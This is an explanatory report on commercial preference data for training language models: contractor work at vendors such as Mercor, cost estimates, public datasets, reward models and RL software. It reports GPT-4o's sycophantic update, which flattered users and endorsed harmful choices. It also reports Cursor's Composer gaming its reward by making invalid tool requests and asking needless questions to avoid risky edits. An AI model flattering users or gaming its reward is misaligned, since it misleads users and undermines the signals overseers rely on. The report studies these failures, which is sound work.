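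*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, including a former content marketer who goes by Katya. On her first Mercor project, she and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. On her next project, she assessed how well chatbots followed instructions in conversations with real users and whether their tone was appropriate.

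Other workers grade the rubrics that people like Katya write, or use those rubrics to grade answers. Some write "stumpers", which are requests that the model fails to complete. These are hard to write because models' mistakes are often counterintuitive. Mercor also has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out the work of an invented company, producing a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts. Another team turns these into tasks for a model.

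Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, told Gold that she asks models the questions a patient would ask and those a doctor would, and steps in when an answer could be misleading or alarmist. Mercor's experts grade answers with a rubric they write after consulting others in their field. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes grading a chatbot's replies to people's personal troubles on a scale of 1 to 5 and justifying each grade in writing.

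Most of this work differs from the InstructGPT task of ranking several answers to the same prompt. Grades for two answers to the same prompt can also provide a ranking, because the higher grade marks the preferred answer. A grade for only one answer can't train a Bradley–Terry reward model, which learns only from comparisons between answers.

| What the worker produces | What the developer can do with it | Reading of "uses RLHF" it could support |
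|---|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | Train a reward model, run DPO or evaluate a model | (a) or (b), depending on the use |
| A grade for one answer | Train a model to predict grades, or evaluate a model | (a) or (b) if grades cover competing answers |
| An ideal answer | Supervised fine-tuning | None |
| A rubric | Reinforcement learning on rubric scores, or evaluation | (c); (b) doubtful |
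| A stumper or a simulated workplace | Reinforcement learning with automatic or rubric scoring, or evaluation | (c) |

Mercor's $614 million could include everything in the table, and nobody has published a breakdown. Some sales involve no new human judgement. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has been looking for failed or acquired start-ups whose code, Slack messages, emails and recorded meetings it can buy. Micro1 generates some of its data automatically, including descriptions of videos. A developer could therefore pay data companies more each year while buying fewer comparisons.

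Developers don't always get the human judgement they pay for. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She told Dzieza that she had started asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to stump them, then using another chatbot to make the result sound more human. The data companies forbid this, and their staff describe filtering out such work as a constant battle.

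### From picking answers to writing rubrics

硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on an interview with Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra, describes how the work has changed. At first, people added simple labels, such as marking stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Later, they picked the best of several answers from a model, the stage the report calls RLHF. More recently, Mercor has recruited PhDs and mathematics olympiad medallists to write solutions and set the marking criteria.

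The reason seems to be that a comparison records which answer someone liked, and people can like a wrong answer. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, calls data about preferred responses "a crude signal". According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding intelligent but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers then began paying professionals to write the closest equivalent of a unit test for a financial analysis or advertising copy.

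According to 硅星人Pro, these tests apply 40 or 50 criteria to some tasks and more than 100 to a few. A vendor may also sell the environment in which the model does the task. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides, which are scored with a rubric by consultants and designers. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments. Mercor has since reported that post-training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks it had prepared raised the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%.

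Vendors have an interest in promoting the move to rubrics and environments, which cost more to make than comparisons. But the workers, who have nothing to gain from the move, describe it too, and it is consistent with NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's use of rubrics. It is not known whether developers buy fewer comparisons than before or have only added other purchases.

Developers may keep using comparisons where experts can't agree on a standard. Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that this was difficult because people find different things funny, and that models would need more local knowledge of humour. A choice between two jokes records one person's taste without requiring them to explain it, though a reward model trained on such choices would still have to average over people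 who disagree.

### What 100,000 comparisons would cost

An academic group could reasonably price an order of about 100,000 comparisons, the old rule of thumb for RLHF. The estimate starts from hourly pay. Surge finds its workers through DataAnnotation, a platform that advertised a starting rate of $20 an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1b revenue* (2025). *Feeding the machine* puts typical pay on DataAnnotation at around $30 an hour. For expert work, Futurism reports that Mercor offered $55 an hour to a woman with a PhD who had been working as a cashier and substitute teacher.

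Four assumptions are needed. One worker judges each comparison. Reading the prompt and both answers and making a choice takes five minutes, which is a guess. The vendor passes two-thirds of its price on to workers, as Mercor does, so the price is 1.5 times the pay. There is no discount for volume and no minimum fee. Then

price = comparisons × minutes ÷ 60 × hourly pay × 1.5.

At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take 8,333 hours. At $30 an hour the workers earn $250,000 and the group pays $375,000.

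| Case | Hourly pay | Minutes per comparison | Workers' pay | Price to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, starting pay | $20 | 2 | $67,000 | $100,000 |
| Central estimate | $30 | 5 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| Experts, same speed | $55 | 5 | $458,000 | $688,000 |
| Experts, long technical answers | $55 | 30 | $2.75 million | $4.1 million |

The time per comparison affects the price most and is the least certain input. The price also excludes collecting prompts, generating answers, writing instructions and training the model. InstructGPT's labellers agreed only 73% of the time, so the group might want three people to judge each pair, which would raise the central estimate to about $1.1 million. Having labellers rank four answers at a time would be cheaper. Each ranking gives six comparisons, so 16,667 rankings would be enough, and at 12 minutes each they would cost $150,000. But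 the six comparisons come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they contain less information than six separate judgements.

Estimates based on pay could also be too low. Surge faces legal claims over unpaid wages and the classification of its workers as contractors, and Scale agreed in April 2026 to settle similar complaints for $12.5 million, according to Bianet.

A well-funded group could probably afford one batch at the central price, but keeping up with a developer would be much harder. Meta ran six rounds of preference collection for Llama 3.1. Buying a batch of this size for each round would cost $2.25 million in total, and Lambert's rough estimate of Meta's spending is at least four times that.

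Outsiders with money may be able to buy some of the same material as the developers. Vendors sell standard datasets to several customers, as Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* notes in its summary of Tong's report. ChinaTalk reports that American labs may pay four or five times more for an exclusive product, to keep their training recipes confidential. A university could in principle buy anything sold without that premium. Ready-made rubrics and environments should suit an outsider's model better than ready-made comparisons, because they can score whatever answers that model produces.

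### What workers cannot tell researchers

Workers' contracts rule out most of the useful answers they could give in interviews, which would otherwise be a much easier way to study commercial preference training. Mercor's contractors work under "hefty non-disclosure agreements", according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). One Mercor agreement that Dzieza describes lets workers say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers who discover the client's identity may not tell anyone, including their colleagues. Projects have code names, and workers are so afraid of being fired that they invent further code names for public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

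A communications specialist who spoke to Bianet under the name Victoria described shrinking time limits, rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions. Bianet identifies the client only as "a leading AI lab". Researchers can learn a fair amount about pay and working conditions from interviews like this, but they can't obtain the labelling instructions and match them to a particular model's behaviour.

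Lifting the confidentiality terms would help only partly, because many workers don't know how their work is used. Katya couldn't have told a researcher whether her lists of criteria went into reinforcement learning or into a test of a finished model. The client knows, and the vendor may know some of it. In March 2026, a hacking group claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, and Meta suspended its contracts with the company within days. Kannegieter writes that Meta was reportedly worried the theft had exposed secrets about how AI labs develop their models.

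## What the GPT-4o rollback revealed about a production pipeline

Contractors rarely know how a developer uses their judgements, and developers seldom explain it. OpenAI made an exception in spring 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear instead of what was accurate or useful. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

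### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. ChatGPT was praising people even when they told it they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. When another user jokingly asked about a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

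Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Staff called the withdrawn model HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and programming.

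### How a second reward can change the winner

The longer account describes OpenAI's post-training in unusually plain terms. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. They began with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers from people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shaped the result. OpenAI wanted these signals to cover whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

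The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

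An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose ChatGPT can give a candid or a flattering answer about the cereal cafe. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. The thumbs reward is 0.3 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If training adds the two rewards, then

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward,

where w is the weight on users' ratings.

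| Weight w | Candid answer | Flattering answer | How often the policy picks the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 27% |

The ranking reverses once w is above one third. The last column assumes that the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, that the policy chooses only between these two, and that the penalty weight β is 0.1. Under the penalised objective, the candid answer's share is the sigmoid of its total reward minus the flattering answer's, divided by β. The flattering answer's share therefore grows well before it outscores the candid one.

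The same numbers can illustrate why each change looked beneficial by itself. At a weight of 0.2, the thumbs reward cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.08. If a second change, such as one to memory, also favoured the flattering answer by 0.12, the candid answer would still lead by 0.08 when that change was tested alone. With both changes, the flattering answer would lead by 0.04.

OpenAI has not published its weights, but researchers at Meta have published theirs for a similar experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained otherwise identical models with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on Love. (They call this reinforcement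 learning, although each update used the best of four sampled answers, which is closer to rejection sampling than to PPO.)

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each model, giving the user reward a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The models' average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Han and colleagues judged the weight of 0.1 a reasonable compromise.

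The problem may stem partly from who rates the answers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts, whereas a ChatGPT user who has described their business plan has a stake in how it is judged. This can't be the whole explanation, since experiments have found that annotators' comparisons also somewhat favor flattery.

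The episode is good evidence that OpenAI used people's judgements as a reward in a product with 500 million weekly users. It doesn't quite establish RLHF in the strict sense (a), because a thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing several. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, which seems likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company also did not explain what data it used for the primary reward. If that reward came from contractors' comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, the update would count as RLHF in the strict sense.

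### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Not reported, but they did not block the release |
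| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on checks by staff | Whether the model behaved as intended in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process | None |

In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out from the other candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. Some experienced people disliked talking to the model, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back despite its good scores. It released the model, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

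The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. If the training had worked at all, ratings were almost certain to rise, whether the answers had become more useful or merely more flattering. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, the model with the best live result also had the largest fall in helpfulness. Meta could see the fall because it scored helpfulness separately, while OpenAI admitted that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

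The two accounts of the staff checks are hard to reconcile. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy before the release. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

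OpenAI also had less excuse for the missing test because sycophancy was a known failure. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Its preference training was routine by April 2025, judging by the signs of maturity discussed earlier, but the company did not test for one of the method's best-known failures. Lambert calls its other checks standard practice and says he would have listed the same ones without OpenAI's account, so the process was probably not unusually careless.

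OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurable results look good, and to test some models with volunteers before launching them.

### What outsiders could find out

ChatGPT users could see the flattery, and because the Model Spec was public, they could also tell that OpenAI had not wanted it. Before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

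Finding the cause was much harder, because the relevant change was in the model's weights and could not be seen in the system prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, made a sensible comparison of genuine leaked copies of the prompt from before and after Sunday's change. The older prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", which seemed an obvious cause. OpenAI later confirmed that this instruction was not the cause, and other observers pointed out that the phrase had been there for much longer.

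An outsider with access to both versions of the model could have measured how much more sycophantic the new one was. To work out how much user ratings, memory and fresher data each contributed, they would have needed what only OpenAI had: versions trained with and without each change, the reward signals, and the weights given to those signals.

It isn't clear that OpenAI ran such a comparison either. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Staff told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But GG was already too sycophantic in March, and a reward introduced in April can't explain that. Willison was surprised to read in the longer account that ratings had apparently not served as a reward until April. OpenAI may have used them in some other way before then,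 since its shorter account describes them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but outsiders can't check.

They also can't settle whether the flattery was deliberate. Lambert reports that many well-respected people in AI thought it was. He disagrees, because people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they weren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. Both accounts could be right if the people training the model weren't aiming for retention but the people choosing between finished versions were.

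### Later failures traced to a reward

We can't infer how often updates fail from one withdrawal in five major updates. This flattery was easy to notice, and OpenAI chose to explain it, but a reward that made a model slightly too agreeable about medical symptoms might never come to light. Later accounts do show that the episode was not unique.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger and less harmful habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. A later analysis linked the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response there as in other responses.

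Staff then compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI understood the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

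This diagnosis is better supported than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI examined the training outputs and their scores. An outsider could have discovered the link with the Nerdy personality by trying each one, but not the reward behind it. OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward depended on people's judgements, so the case is stronger evidence about rewards for personality than about RLHF.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its programming model into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor then began counting invalid requests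 as failures. It also changed the reward after the model started asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, because people trying to get something done will object. That is plausible for programmers, who can see whether the code works. But many of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 could judge an answer only by reading it, and those in the A/B test seemed to like the answers they got.

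## Public preference data, reward models and software

Researchers who can't see OpenAI's reward signals can still build their own preference-training pipeline by downloading public comparisons of model answers, ready-made reward models, and reinforcement learning software. Some developers use the same software, but most of the public comparisons cover answers from models that are now years old.

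### The main public datasets

Anthropic released one of the first large public preference datasets, HH-RLHF, in 2022. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between pairs of its replies, judging some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the judge instead, while NVIDIA used human judges for HelpSteer3-Preference. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and compar:IA, a French government website, also publish votes from the general public. Visitors to either site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.

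| Dataset | Date | Size | Who judged | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs | Crowdworkers | MIT (permissive) |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Arena human preference set | Votes from April to July 2025 | 140,000 conversations | Visitors to the site | Prompts CC-BY-4.0; answers under each provider's terms |
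| compar:IA, combined release | July 2026 | 641,277 conversation turns with about 208,000 reactions | Visitors, mostly French-speaking | Open Licence 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0, with limits on training |

*Pref-CTRL* (2026) gives the size of HH-RLHF, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives that of UltraFeedback. LMArena (2025), the company behind Arena, describes its own release, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets out the licence terms. The figures for compar:IA are from *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which uses the 137,293 French votes left after removing ties, other languages and turns without votes. The usable part of a release can therefore be much smaller than its stated size.

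NVIDIA probably took the most care over its labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and the company Translated supplied those for other languages. Annotators on the science questions needed a relevant degree, and nobody was allowed to use a language model to help them decide.

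The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and averaged them. If five people gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the team would discard the last two and record the rounded average of the rest, −2. It dropped a pair if those three judgements differed by more than two points. The remaining judgements agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This figure can't be compared with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, partly because NVIDIA had removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. A reward model trained on this data will learn little about questions on which reasonable people differ.

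The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called one slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect Scale AI trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier.

The French data is larger but comes with more restrictions. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They bar training on answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones. At the time, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site had drawn pairs evenly from all 104, about 48% of pairs would have included a proprietary answer, and a team running DPO would have had to leave those out. The voters also aren't a cross-section of France, because schools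 and universities use the site heavily.

Other recent releases are narrower. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries for its Community Alignment dataset, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 votes on pairs of websites built by models, and 6,390 of those votes are public. Its researchers discarded votes from users who spent less than a minute trying out the two sites.

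Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because data vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy.

### Why old comparisons teach a new model less

Preference data goes out of date because each label records only which of two particular answers is better. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, and an old pair contains answers worth 3 and 5. If a new model already writes answers worth 8, the pair contains no information about what would make them a 9. A reward model trained on many such pairs has to extrapolate to better answers from the differences it has learned. DPO would train the new model to favour the 5 over the 3, although it would seldom write either. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not even be correct, only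 better than the alternative.

The answers in HH-RLHF came from a few models that were weak by 2025 standards. Even HelpSteer3 uses answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and its prompts were written by April 2024. It contains no examples of the mistakes that models have started making since then.

Researchers still use these sets because there is little to replace them. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on reward models, draws on about 109,000 pairs from four public collections, including HelpSteer3 and a set of 80,000 that the Chinese company Skywork selected from older sources.

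NVIDIA's practice suggests roughly how long preference data stays useful. HelpSteer3 was still useful for Nemotron 3 Nano later in 2025, but the company added newer comparisons for Nemotron 3.5 Super in 2026. Some preferences probably stay useful longer than others. People will keep wanting answers in the language they asked in, but a preference for code that runs is little help in choosing between two answers that both run.

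A team can avoid the problem by taking public prompts, generating new answers with its own model and having them judged. By the estimate given earlier, having people judge 100,000 pairs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lambert notes that many new projects therefore use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

### Labels that come from proprietary models

UltraFeedback avoided careless crowdwork by using GPT-4 to label its data, but users of the set inherit GPT-4's mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picks the right answer 86% of the time on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. If it had been equally accurate on one pair from each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, about 9,000 of the labels would be wrong. GPT-4 is also known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it, and a reward model trained on its labels learns this consistent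 bias. Random errors on the same scale might not matter much, because they would tend to cancel out.

The same bias can affect the tests. RewardBench used GPT-4 to decide the correct choice for some of its harder chat questions. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels therefore has an advantage on those questions, even if people would disagree with the labels.

OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict what a company may do with GPT-4's judgements, so a start-up might be able to study UltraFeedback but not build a product on it. Anyone who wants to extend the dataset with the same judge has to buy more judgements from OpenAI, which is possible only while OpenAI offers that model.

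This dependence is weaker than it was in 2023 because capable judges with open weights are now available. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* ran eight of them on votes from Arena and compar:IA, and six had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A team that downloads such a judge can keep the same version for years and examine its biases directly, though its labels are still a model's predictions of what people prefer.

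### How Arena's data reaches developers

LMArena publishes only part of the data its visitors produce, and the companies whose models compete on the site can obtain more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much more, using combined records of about 2 million "battles" between pairs of models. The records covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

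OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together had received an estimated 61.4%, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had 68 times as much data as a group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI.

Singh and colleagues give several reasons for the imbalance. The site showed some companies' models much more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while one from the smaller company Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Open models were more likely to disappear from the rotation. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions at once, including 27 from Meta before Llama 4. When the researchers tested three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts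 rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Developers also get different amounts of Arena data depending on who runs their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often has to rely on the public releases or ask LMArena for 20% of the data from its model's battles. If each model received 10,000 prompts, the company would have all of them and the developer at most 2,000.

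The estimated shares, however, are based on how often each provider's models appeared in battles. A company's server receives the prompt in a battle but presumably not the vote that follows, so the shares are better evidence of unequal access to prompts than of unequal access to people's preferences. Two companies can also receive the same prompt, since every battle involves two models.

Prompts alone can still be valuable. Singh and colleagues made three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, using supervised fine-tuning in which Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. The training apparently made the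 model better at the kinds of things Arena's visitors ask, and some of their prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models had 40.9% of the battles, far more than the 8.8% it attributes to the study. But LMArena counted models with open weights, such as Llama and Gemma, while Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open ones. Adding the study's two groups of open models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

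LMArena also replied that any provider can test as many versions as it likes if there is capacity, and that large laboratories test more because they build more models. It had helped Cohere, where many of the study's authors work, to test nine models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. It shows the strongest models more often because visitors prefer them. These are reasonable explanations of how the imbalance arose without favouritism, but the imbalance remains, because a small laboratory would have to train 27 versions to test that many.

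The operators are right that the 112% gain doesn't show a model would rise by a similar amount on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a model as the judge and a fixed set of questions. In their reply, they don't dispute the figures for OpenAI and Google or the difference between full access and 20%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept both companies' shares in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Both sides had something at stake, since Cohere's models compete on the site and LMArena's business depends on people trusting it.

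### How good the public reward models are

A reward model can be more useful to outsiders than the comparisons it was trained on, because it can score any new answer. To build a better reward model, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, far more than people could label, and kept 26 million after a two-stage selection. People supervised the quality of the labels, and language models extended the process to the rest of the collection under human guidance. At the central rate in the cost estimate above, collecting one human judgment for each of the 26 million pairs would cost nearly $100 million.

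The developers trained eight reward models on this data, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the 8-billion model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks, and that a version with 1.7 billion parameters did better on average than the best earlier model with 70 billion. A university can run a model of that size on a single graphics card. But language models did much of the labelling, so a policy trained with one of these reward models would learn people's preferences partly through the language models' judgements.

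Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, by contrast, used their 40,000 human-labelled pairs to turn a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into a reward model. It scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 percentage points above the best results they knew of. Public reward models have thus improved through both careful labelling and large amounts of data.

In most of these benchmarks, the reward model scores a good answer and a bad one, and passes if the good answer scores higher. Guessing would give 50%. By 2025, the best models scored more than 95% on the original RewardBench, but Wang and colleagues think it is no longer a useful test. In its mathematics questions, for instance, the good answers put the final result in a box and the bad ones put it after the heading "Answer". A reward model could pass by giving boxed answers higher scores, without checking any mathematics.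 On RM-Bench, a harder test with similar categories, the best earlier model scored only 70.1%, and 56.1% on the most difficult part.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers chosen by others, while a policy in training produces new ones and moves towards whatever scores well. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards. That would lower the benchmark score by at most about a point. But if the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, there is a 15% chance that at least one has the flaw, and with 64 answers the chance is 47%. Training then reinforces the flawed answer because it scores highest. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about simply picking the best-scoring of many answers, where having more answers to choose from can make reward hacking worse.

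The match between the reward model and the policy probably matters too. RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to the original benchmark, also tests how often a reward model picks the best answer. Lambert cites its paper as evidence that on-policy data is valuable. If that is right, the reward model at the top of a leaderboard may not be the best choice for a particular policy. A team can use benchmark scores to rule out poor reward models, but it has to train policies with the good ones to choose among them.

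Outsiders can't compare the public reward models with those used to train ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release theirs or publish their scores. The companies can also retrain a reward model on their policy's latest answers as soon as the policy starts to exploit the old one, an advantage that a benchmark wouldn't show.

### What the training software does

Reinforcement learning on a language model needs software that can run several large models together. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes four in the standard PPO setup: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a critic, also called a value model. The frozen copy supplies the probabilities for the drift penalty. The critic estimates what reward to expect, so that training can respond to whether an answer did better or worse than expected. If each model has 7 billion parameters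 stored at two bytes apiece, the four take up 56 gigabytes before training begins.

In each step, the policy generates a batch of answers, the other three models evaluate them, and the software updates the policy and the critic. A run repeats this hundreds of times. After every update, the copy of the policy that generates answers needs the new weights, or it will keep using the old ones.

Several public libraries handle this work. Liu and colleagues name TRL as one of the most widely used. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, maintains TRL, which covers PPO, DPO and GRPO. OpenRLHF is an independent open-source project. ByteDance started veRL, NVIDIA maintains NeMo-RL, and slime comes from Zhipu and researchers at Tsinghua University. Older options include trlX and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat.

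Some developers use this software to train models they release. NVIDIA has used NeMo-RL for its Nemotron models and Zhipu has used slime for its GLM models, so an outsider can download much the same code that these two companies run. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the software they use.

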